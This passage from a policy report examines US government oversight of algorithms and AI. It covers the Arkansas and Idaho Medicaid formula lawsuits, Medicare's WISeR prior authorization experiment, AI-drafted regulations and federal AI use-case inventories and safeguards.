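The state did publish a rulemaking notice in late 2015 about renewing and combining two Medicaid programs. The plaintiffs objected that the notice never specifically disclosed the new way of setting hours. The state argued that it had substantially complied with the notice law and that the people affected knew about the change. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win their claim that the notice was inadequate.

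The ruling is a limited guide for federal agencies because it rests on Arkansas's administrative procedure law and the court was reviewing a temporary order. The court did not decide that the formula was inaccurate or that every algorithm needs public comment.

The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled on May 14, 2018 that the state had given inadequate notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. That week the state adopted an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm without public notice. Griffen blocked that rule as well. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), he reasoned that people would probably lose hours before anyone considered their comments. He also held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two in 2019. The court held that the department had complied with his May 14 order when it adopted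 the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The dispute also hurt people waiting for care. State officials said Griffen's rulings, combined with federal guidance, left them unable to enroll new people or carry out regular assessments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments in a program that served 8,800 people.

Describing the tiers would have added only a few paragraphs to a notice the state was already publishing in 2015, though defenders of speed could still blame that backlog on procedure. With that description, nurses could have applied the proposed tiers to patients they knew and reported where the hours were too low. The state might have ignored them, but it would have had a much stronger defense in court.

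### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has used private companies to review certain treatments in six states since January 1, 2026. The companies may use AI in these reviews, which are part of an experiment called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced the model in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

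Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. She can send the patient's records to the reviewing company before giving the injection. If the company approves, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, she can resubmit the request as often as she likes, or give the injection and appeal the denied claim. She can also skip the request, but the company will then review her claim before Medicare pays it.

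#### The notice and the legal authority

CMS published the plan in the Federal Register six months before it took effect, as a notice with a start date rather than a proposal for comment. It acted under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets HHS test new ways of paying for care and waive some legal requirements to do so. CMS waived provisions that could have limited its use of prior authorization or restricted who could carry it out.

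Mandatory Medicare models have to go through notice and comment, while voluntary ones can start with an announcement, according to McDermott+'s *Three key takeaways from the CMS Innovation Center’s new WISeR Model*. The consulting firm says CMS avoided rulemaking by classifying WISeR as voluntary. The reviewing companies did choose to join, and doctors can choose whether to ask for approval in advance, but a doctor who provides a covered service in one of the six states can't avoid the companies.

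In May 2026, GAO disagreed with HHS's claim that the WISeR notice was guidance and changed nobody's rights. GAO called doctors' participation "largely involuntary" and found that the notice effectively transferred decisions from Medicare's usual claims contractors to companies that could reach different results. The usual contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, while the WISeR companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. GAO also cited a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court found that changing who decided certain Medicare claims substantially affected the care providers who submitted them.

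GAO concluded that the notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. It did not decide whether CMS should have taken public comments. But GAO used the APA's definition of a rule, and its reasons for rejecting the exception for procedural rules would help someone argue in court that CMS should have taken comments. HHS could still rely on the APA's exemption for benefits. It had a policy of taking comments on most benefits rules despite the exemption, but withdrew it in 2025.

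A separate provision of Medicare law requires rulemaking to change the substantive standards that govern benefits or payment. That may help explain why CMS emphasizes that WISeR leaves coverage and payment criteria unchanged. GAO responds that a change in procedure can still affect which claims Medicare pays.

Congress could have ended WISeR after GAO's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*, Congress treats publication of such a decision in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule, which lets members use a fast-track procedure to overturn the rule. The Senate defeated an attempt to do this in July, in a 46 to 50 vote along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

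#### The case for the model and its first months

CMS argues that WISeR will save money and protect patients from treatments they don't need. In its notice, it cites an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of US health spending, and an earlier Medicare experiment with prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance rides, which cut spending without harming quality of care or access to it. Private Medicare plans told CMS that their software could approve clear-cut requests almost instantly. CMS excluded from WISeR services that are given only to hospital inpatients or are too risky to delay, and it requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on any refusal.

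The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to CMS two weeks after the notice appeared. It warned that poor training data could lead to improper denials, and that companies paid to avoid spending might refuse necessary care. CMS partly addresses the second concern, because a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But many patients may not appeal, so companies still have an incentive to refuse doubtful requests.

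The early problems were more basic. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warning letters that CMS sent between January and March 2026 to four of the six companies:

- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company was meant to decide within three.
- In Arizona, CMS learned that the company had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients.
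- In Washington, CMS raised concerns about blank or incomplete letters and patterns of denials.
- In Ohio, the company's online portal was due to open on January 5 but was still not working by February 5, the extended deadline.

The New Jersey company said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. The Arizona company blamed technical faults and a "compressed onboarding timeline" and said its medical reviews were unaffected.

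In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group critical of WISeR, sued for records about the program. The group's own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), says that about 1,000 pages of them show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Complaints alone can't establish how often the companies wrongly refused care, and Hanson notes that the warning letters can't either. In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

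CMS has made some corrections. In April, it delayed WISeR's reviews of deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure to allow more time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The letters also show that CMS set deadlines and, in Ohio, threatened to withhold pay.

A comment period might not have prevented the failures, since nobody can tell from a proposal that a portal will open late. A trial run with a few hospitals would have been a better test. Comments would have been more useful on the payment scheme, which was already in the notice. The AMA raised its concerns without a comment period, but CMS didn't have to answer them publicly before the program began.

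HHS used even less procedure for another AI project that may affect hospitals' funding. In May 2026, it announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight Initiative, which uses AI to re-score at least five years of audit data for organizations that receive $1 million or more a year in federal funds. The results can lead HHS to withhold payments or suspend awards. The National Law Review reports that HHS launched the project by press release and has not publicly disclosed or validated its AI method. HHS can plausibly call this an internal procedure if auditors use the scores only to decide where to look, but that argument is weaker if HHS stops a payment because of a score alone.

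### Lighter forms of public notice

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a narrower kind of notice. If an agency retrieves records by a person's name or number, it must publish a description of the records, including whom they cover, where they come from and how the agency uses and shares them. It must also give the public 30 days to comment on a new routine use. But if an agency adds AI to a database without changing what it collects, why it collects it or who receives it, the old notice may still suffice. For example, a notice about a benefits database could accurately list medical histories and their sources without explaining that software now scores the histories.

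M-25-21's duty to take feedback "where appropriate" is weaker than the APA's notice-and-comment process, which requires agencies to publish a proposal and answer significant comments. A person whom the agency never consulted can't sue under the memorandum. Feedback can still reveal problems that officials miss. For example, a patient can report a blank decision letter without knowing anything about the software behind it. But people can only comment on an AI system if they know about it, and OMB no longer requires agencies to notify the people whom a system harms.

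OMB took public comments on its draft of M-24-10, as the AI in Government Act required. The comment round ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and accounted for only about five months of the memorandum's long delay.

OMB does not appear to have published a draft of M-25-21 for comment. It issued the memorandum 70 days after the executive order that called for it. Omitting a public draft may have been lawful, because the Act clearly requires one for the original memorandum but is less clear about later versions. Still, the public lost the chance to object to particular deletions, and OMB did not have to explain them one by one.

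### AI that writes regulations

Agencies can also use AI to draft rules. In December 2025, the Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica reports that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

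The plan keeps notice and comment, so the public would still see a proposed rule, and comments might improve a poor draft. Much of a rule writer's work is routine, such as summarizing earlier rules and putting citations in order, and a careful lawyer could save time by having AI do it.

The department risks treating the reasons for a rule as filler. One employee recalled the presenter describing most of a rule's preamble as "word salad". Yet the preamble is where the agency sets out its evidence and, in the final rule, responds to comments. If Gemini writes a plausible reason that no official has considered, commenters will spend their time on an argument that played no part in the decision. A court could also strike down the rule for lack of reasoned decision-making.

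Errors are another concern. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having a high school intern write the rules. An employee recalled that the demonstration produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. An expert would notice that omission at once, but a wrong number in a rule about gas pipelines is harder to spot. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

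Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and added, "We're flooding the zone." If the department can draft a proposal in 20 minutes, it could publish proposals much faster than outsiders can study them. An airline can hire more lawyers to keep up, but a small safety group may have to choose which proposals to read. The department could address this by publishing fewer proposals at once or allowing more time for comment.

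A leaked DOGE presentation, which The Washington Post reported in July 2025, proposed using AI on a larger scale, to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The software would draft the documents, and lawyers would edit them. But an agency usually has to take comments before it repeals a rule, just as it does before it issues one. The agency could claim good cause to skip them, but it would struggle to show that the public had little interest in so many rules.

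It is unclear how far these plans have spread. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no government-wide plan to write rules with AI. Two of them doubted the Transportation Department's claim to be leading such a plan, and one of the two called it "a marketing thing".

### How comments affect speed and results

Some legal scholars argue that rulemaking has become "ossified" because, since the mid-1970s, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many demands that agencies take too long to issue necessary rules or avoid rulemaking altogether. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) examined every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, comparing the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed. They found mixed and relatively weak evidence of a serious or widespread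 problem, and even in the later period agencies issued many rules, relatively quickly. Their earlier study of rules from across the government, covering the 1980s to 2006, also found no strong evidence of ossification.

Pierce, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the study contradicts the ossification thesis and that the problem has serious effects. Interior is only one department, and data on published proposals can't directly show how many rules officials abandoned before that stage because the work looked too expensive. But anecdotes about slow rules are weak evidence too. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that White House review might have delayed a rule that took years, but so might uncertainty about policy or a dispute inside the agency.

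Even a fairly quick rulemaking could be too slow for AI if the agency had to repeat it for every new version of a model. The agency can avoid repeating it by writing the rule about the standard instead of the software. Arkansas could have taken comments on the tiers and the hours assigned to each, then updated its program without new comments as long as those stayed the same. This wouldn't work for a model with no written standard, but an agency could still take comments on the error rate it will accept and on when a human must decide.

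It is harder to measure how much comments improve rules, because an agency may change its proposal for other reasons, or write a cautious one because it expects objections. Organized groups have the staff to follow the Federal Register, so they can dominate the comments. The AMA and the American Hospital Association wrote to CMS about WISeR. They know how denials affect patients, but their members also earn more when Medicare pays more claims. The Arkansas plaintiffs, on their own, would have been unlikely to find a notice about renewing Medicaid programs. A legal aid group could have read it for them, but that would have helped only if the notice had mentioned the algorithm.

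Agencies also avoid the process when they can. Raso's *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* found that agencies used exemptions to skip rulemaking procedures for more than 90% of rules where a lawsuit was unlikely. Some of those exemptions may have been justified, but agencies used them less often as the threat of a lawsuit grew. People are unlikely to sue over an AI system if they don't know the agency used it.

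## Public inventories and the April 2026 compliance deadline

An agency's use-case inventory is usually the only way for the public to learn that it uses an AI system, and the main public source on whether it has put M-25-21's safeguards in place. In the 2025 inventories, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and designated 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Most of the high-impact entries lacked some of the information agencies should provide about their safeguards. Agencies then had until April 3, 2026 to document the safeguards or stop using the AI. Their responses are the best available evidence of whether the safeguards themselves were missing or only the documentation.

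### How an agency compiles its inventory

OMB writes new instructions for the inventory each year. For 2025, it told agencies to submit their lists by December 22 and post a public version by January 28, 2026. It had originally wanted the lists public by December 2 but postponed the date because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB had published its instructions in earlier years but at first didn't publish the 2025 ones, so most outsiders couldn't tell whether an agency was late. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* relied on a copy the outlet had obtained.

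Agencies must list AI that they are developing, buying, piloting or fully using, and any they have retired since the last inventory. This includes AI inside other software and AI that another party developed or bought for them. If staff are unsure whether to list something, OMB tells them to include it.

A full entry has 23 fields, though some apply only to certain uses. For the résumé software, staff would describe the problem it is meant to solve, its expected benefits and output. They would name the vendor, give the start date, and say whether the software has an authorization to operate and whether it handles personal information. They would describe the data used to train or evaluate it, list any demographic traits it uses as inputs, and link to the privacy impact assessment if it is public.

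If the software is high-impact and fully deployed, staff have to fill in nine more fields. Seven correspond to the minimum practices, and the other two cover the AI's potential effects and whether someone independent reviewed it. Staff write their own answer only for potential effects and choose from set options for the rest. An agency can therefore report that it tested the résumé software without saying how many résumés it used or how many the software misread. Agencies don't have to fill in these fields for a high-impact tool that is still in development or in a pilot.

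The shortcut for common commercial software covers 20 activities, including scheduling meetings, drafting documents, writing code and unlocking a phone with a face scan. Agencies certify that they use AI for these activities and post a separate list. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has one file for individual uses and another for consolidated ones. The shortcut is sensible, since the public would learn very little from 23 fields about unlocking a phone. But it also makes the total a poor guide to how many employees use AI, because an agency could report chatbot use by thousands of employees in a few lines. An OMB official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had each given at least one chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

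The inventory excludes basic and applied research, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. Agencies must still list a research project if its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency, or if the AI already significantly influences decisions about people.

An agency can withhold a use from the public version of its inventory if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. It must still publish whatever details it can, and OMB forbids withholding to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily check whether agencies follow that rule. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* explains that OMB builds its government-wide file from the lists that agencies have already made public. A use that an agency wrongly leaves off its own list will therefore be missing from that file too.

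### Errors in earlier inventories

GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022. Fifteen of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some entries omitted the system's stage of development, and two agencies had listed software they later decided was not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, but by the summer of 2024 it had marked none of those recommendations complete. It had checked newer inventories from DHS and VA and found that both still had gaps. In a separate audit of AI for cybersecurity at DHS, GAO found that one of the two uses the department listed was not AI.

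*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. So the problem predates the current administration and its push for speed.

OMB improved the process in 2024 by adding fields about risk and publishing the combined file on GitHub. But agencies still disagree about what to count. Current federal employees told Brookings that some agencies list statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, and that some enter the same tool several times for different offices. Some of those duplicate entries have different risk classifications.

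### Why reported growth ranges from 69% to 105%

News reports give two figures for the growth in AI uses from 2024 to 2025 because OMB published the 2024 list before all the agencies had reported.

| | 2024 list, December 2024 | 2024 list, January 2025 | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Agencies | 37 | 41 | 41 or 56 |
| Uses in the risk category that requires safeguards | 227 | 351 | 445 |
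| Growth from this list to the 2025 list | 105% | 69% | |

The earlier total appears in FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* and the later one in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. Between the two, the number of uses that affected rights or safety rose by 124, the same number the Justice Department reported, so Justice probably missed the first release.

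Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* calculated 105% growth from the first 2024 total, while Brookings calculated 69% from the second. The lower figure is better because it doesn't count late reports as growth. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the second total, 2,133, but says the number of use cases more than doubled, which is true only when measured from the first.

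Even 69% probably overstates how much AI use grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected fuller reporting of research projects, not a major change in what the agency does. Without NASA, the increase was about 51%. The total also includes many projects that are not in use. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, the online register built from OMB's file, agencies described 1,040 of the 3,611 uses as deployed and 1,479 as still in development or acquisition.

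Sources also disagree on how many agencies are in the 2025 list. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted inventories, while Brookings and the register list 41, though all three give the same total of 3,611 uses. The other 15 most likely told OMB that they used no AI or reported only common commercial tools, since OMB requires a response in both cases. If so, comparing the 56 with the 41 agencies in the 2024 list would wrongly suggest that participation had jumped.

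### Missing information about safeguards

Brookings found gaps in the entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. The register shows what agencies reported for each safeguard, but it covers all 445 high-impact uses, including those not yet deployed.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| AI impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
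| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Consultation with users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

Agencies were allowed to leave many of these fields blank. For example, more than half of VA's 215 high-impact uses were not fully deployed, so VA didn't have to fill in the extra fields for them. Brookings counts only deployed uses, so its figure is the better measure of missing information.

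#### The version of the data

Brookings published its finding on April 15, 2026, 12 days after the compliance deadline and one day after OMB last updated its combined file. The file does not appear to include the changes that agencies made to meet the deadline. VA told FedScoop in April that it had complied with OMB's requirements, and it filled in the nine fields for 90 deployed uses, but OMB's file shows completed testing for only 45 uses across the whole government. The 85% figure therefore mostly describes the inventories before the deadline.

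Brookings doesn't report how many high-impact uses were deployed, but there were at most 445. If all 90 of VA's entries were incomplete in OMB's file, filling them in with VA's update would lower the share with gaps by at least 20 percentage points.

OMB's file was still out of date months later. When the register's compilers rebuilt the register in August, it showed 238 uses at DHS, 55 of them high-impact. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* gives the same numbers for the department's January inventory, but DHS had since changed several classifications and deleted an entry. Anyone checking whether a particular tool now has its safeguards has to look on the agency's own website.

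#### Missing safeguards or missing paperwork

At VA, much of the gap was probably missing paperwork. Martorana (2025), then the government's chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that by mid-December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that affected rights or safety. VA had 145 of the 227 such uses at the time. Even if the other agencies had assessed all 82 of theirs, VA must have completed at least 100 assessments.

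Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that VA's 2024 inventory had described how the agency was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses, but that the 2025 version lacked the same detail. She thought VA might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

The Justice Department's gaps look more like missing safeguards. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses and was still working on monitoring and fail-safes. FedScoop adds that the FBI had already deployed these tools for law enforcement and had bought all but one from vendors it did not name. ICE's January entry for Mobile Fortify was similar.

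An agency that writes "in progress" reports that the work is unfinished, but one that leaves the field blank may have finished it. OMB's file lists pre-deployment testing as in progress for 82 uses. If agencies followed the instructions and filled in the field only for deployed tools, they were using all 82 before they had finished testing them. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* points out that agencies could keep running high-impact systems during the year OMB gave them to comply, so unfinished work in January was not necessarily a violation.

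Agencies had largely missed an earlier deadline. M-24-10 required them to have safeguards in place by December 2024, but ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) found that 206 of the 227 uses received extensions of up to a year. Martorana wrote that OMB granted extensions "in select cases", although 91% of the uses received one. The extensions are compatible with her figures on completed assessments, because a tool could have an assessment and still need more time for something like an appeals process.

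### How agencies met the April deadline

Agencies had a year's notice of the April 2026 deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that they in effect had two years, since M-24-10 had required similar safeguards since March 2024. After the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | Response | What was still missing |
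|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Nothing reported |
| Labor | Said that it had paused or ended any use that fell short; listed one high-impact tool, which removes personal information | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Said that it had removed uses that fell short; kept one high-impact use | Monitoring plans and independent review |
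| State | Retired one of its three high-impact uses | Information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses | Not required after reclassification |
| GSA | Posted its inventory late and said it had not had to end any use | Risk categories |
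| Commerce, HHS, DHS, Justice and Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply | Unknown |

VA's response is the best evidence that a deadline can work. VA has almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It published information that had been missing in January and withdrew four tools. VA wrote its own entries, so they can't establish how good the testing was, but an inspector general now has specific statements to check.

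The other responses show that agencies could meet the deadline without finishing the safeguards. An agency with an unfinished tool could reclassify it, as Energy did with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That change may well have been correct, since Copilot is a general office tool and staff who use it to draft emails don't need an appeals process. But Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions, and the timing invites suspicion because the safeguards were just falling due.

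An agency could also have avoided the deadline by not classifying a tool as high-impact. The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. Months later, its inspector general concluded that the agency's fraud-detection pilot was probably high-impact.

Agencies used waivers less than any other way of avoiding the requirements. OMB told agencies to publish a summary of every active waiver by April 3, but most inventories don't mention any. The Energy Department had one of the few waivers in use, for the document-search tool at Los Alamos. In the compliance plans Langevin reviewed, the Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders said they did not expect to need waivers.

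The small number of waivers does not show that agencies had completed the safeguards. An agency must give written reasons for a waiver, but it can move a tool back to a pilot, or leave a safeguard unfinished and hope nobody objects, with much less explanation. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies settle into the process, and thinks they could show "how risk management implementation is really going".

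Justice, DHS and HHS posted nothing, yet they had 171 of the 445 high-impact uses in OMB's file, or 38%. DHS had the best excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. But Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse the department from its legal obligations, since officials had known the deadline was coming.

DHS has since posted an update. What the other four departments have done is less clear, and OMB's file is too outdated to show it. The uncertainty is greatest at Justice, which had 114 high-impact uses. It reported before the deadline that work on all the required safeguards was underway, so by April 3 it had many safeguards to finish or uses to switch off.

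### Homeland Security's late update

FedScoop reported in July that DHS had posted its updated inventory, more than three months late. The department had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology credited DHS for revising the list instead of leaving it unchanged for a year, but he found the changes "puzzling and uneven".

Some entries became less informative. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without giving a reason, and removed the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to pilot status, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". The tool might qualify for the pilot exemption if its use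 is limited in scale and duration, but ICE did not explain the change.

Other entries improved. DHS explained its downgrade of a tool that searches visa records, arguing that officers use it as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) upgraded a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeals process was not applicable. Bowman objected because he thought the tool could lead to someone being detained or kept from traveling.

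ICE's updated entry for a translation tool added a detailed account of the vendor, the risks and the precautions. It also showed that officers had been using the tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed, so for about a year the public had no way of knowing that a high-impact tool was in use.

DHS also retired two high-impact tools at ICE. One had been in use since 2019 and scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. DHS did not explain either decision. It may have retired the tools because they couldn't meet the requirements, which the deadline was meant to enforce, or because they weren't useful. Publishing the reasons would help other agencies that are considering similar software.

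#### The October critique

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal AI transparency standards. Levinson-Waldman, a sharp critic of DHS, works at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

GAO's conclusion appears more favorable. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. GAO did not check whether the tools worked or the safeguards were finished. Because agencies can answer "in-progress", an inventory can contain all the required information while safeguards remain unfinished.

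Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also object that the inventory doesn't give the public enough detail to judge the risks of particular systems. The updated entry for Mobile Fortify supports their objection. ICE now reports that it has "sufficient monitoring protocols" for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it doesn't give the results or an error rate, so a person the app misidentified couldn't tell from the entry how often that happens. OMB is partly to blame because it doesn't instruct agencies to report those numbers.

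Other evidence suggests that the department's public list has left out whole systems. Records released through a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in operation in May 2024, when only 23 appeared in the public inventory, according to Lawfare. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had listed internally but left out of the public inventory without a formal justification. Some of these omissions may have been lawful, since agencies can withhold sensitive law enforcement details. But without written reasons, neither the public nor an auditor can tell which ones were.

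The next inventory may show whether DHS has become more open. In September 2026, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that Wilkinson says would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior in advance. ICE told her it would assess any role AI plays in the work, and that its use of AI is subject to documentation and reporting requirements. If the contractor uses AI for the work, the system should appear in the inventory unless ICE has legal grounds to withhold it. The department's AI directive bans some kinds of large-scale surveillance, but Bowman says the Chief AI Officer could waive the ban indefinitely and without notifying Congress or the public.

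## Checks after an AI system is in use

Checks after deployment work only if someone notices an error, has the power to correct it, and does so before the harm is permanent. Supporters of lighter checks before deployment can argue that skipped steps matter little if agencies check carefully afterward, because a month of real use produces more evidence than most agencies could gather in advance.

### Idaho's budget formula

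A long lawsuit in Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, tested almost every kind of check on a piece of software already in use. The state's Medicaid program pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities, who might otherwise have to live in institutions. Each year an assessor visits the participants and records their needs, and the software calculates a budget from this record.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the software started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Idaho branch represented the participants, describes the tool as an Excel spreadsheet. The tool was far simpler than current AI, but the state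 had derived its formula statistically from past cases and refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret.

The participants sued in January 2012. According to their complaint, which Courthouse News published, the state had cut budgets by as much as 42% without explanation. The court ordered the state to reveal the formula and restored the budgets while the case continued.

In March 2016, the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state started with 3,512 participants' records, but its statistical software could use only 733. One faulty record listed a budget of $24 million. State officials themselves estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the court replied that hundreds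 of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was sound.

### Performance monitoring

To monitor an AI system, an agency needs a way to find out whether the system's outputs were right. This is hard for the résumé software because the agency sees how the people it hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. To check the rejections, staff would have to re-evaluate a random sample of the rejected applications.

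The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the software normally misjudges 5% of applicants, and a vendor's update raises that to 8%. If staff check 100 cases a month, they should expect eight errors instead of five, but even at the old rate they would find eight or more in about one month in eight. If they check 1,000, they should expect 80 errors instead of 50, and the old rate would almost never produce that many.

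OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI through testing and periodic human review "where feasible", and to have a plan for switching it off if it is not performing "at an appropriate level". Agencies decide what that level is and how often to check. An agency that never sets a threshold can let the error rate rise without ever being required to act.

Idaho officials knew they should recalculate the budget tool every year but never did. They also never checked how many people's budgets it set too low. A program manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool, but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the lawsuit. The court later ordered the state to plan regular tests.

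### Human review and staff cuts

Human reviewers need time, evidence other than the AI's answer, and permission to overrule it. Idaho once had such a process, which it later abolished. A person reconsidered the software's budget figure, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose. That is probably higher than the tool's overall error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to seek a review, but the reviewers clearly did more than approve the software's answers.

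Federal agencies may struggle to staff reviews like these. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He blamed cuts to staff and contract support, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore." He wants AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and report back to staff.

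Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework, a thorough analysis of its networks and continuous monitoring. These are sensible security measures because they limit what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach. They would not reveal that an agent had misread a farmer's loan application that it was allowed to access.

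M-25-21 still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and Rojas was not announcing a department policy. His remark is better evidence of a staff shortage than of how the department decides loans or benefits. He also called for more regulation of AI and said he "kind of" disagreed with giving AI companies free rein.

Officials from other agencies described different approaches at the same conference:

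- **Customs and Border Protection:** An adviser to the chief information officer supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared the situation to giving a child a gun, since the person who hands it over remains responsible.
- **National Institutes of Health:** Staff are building infrastructure for deploying AI together with rules on data and spending.
- **State Department:** New foreign service officers learn how to use AI tools and when not to.
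- **National Nuclear Security Administration:** Staff may use only specific models, which the agency monitors continuously.

Training and approved models can prevent some errors, but they do not replace a person who checks an individual decision.

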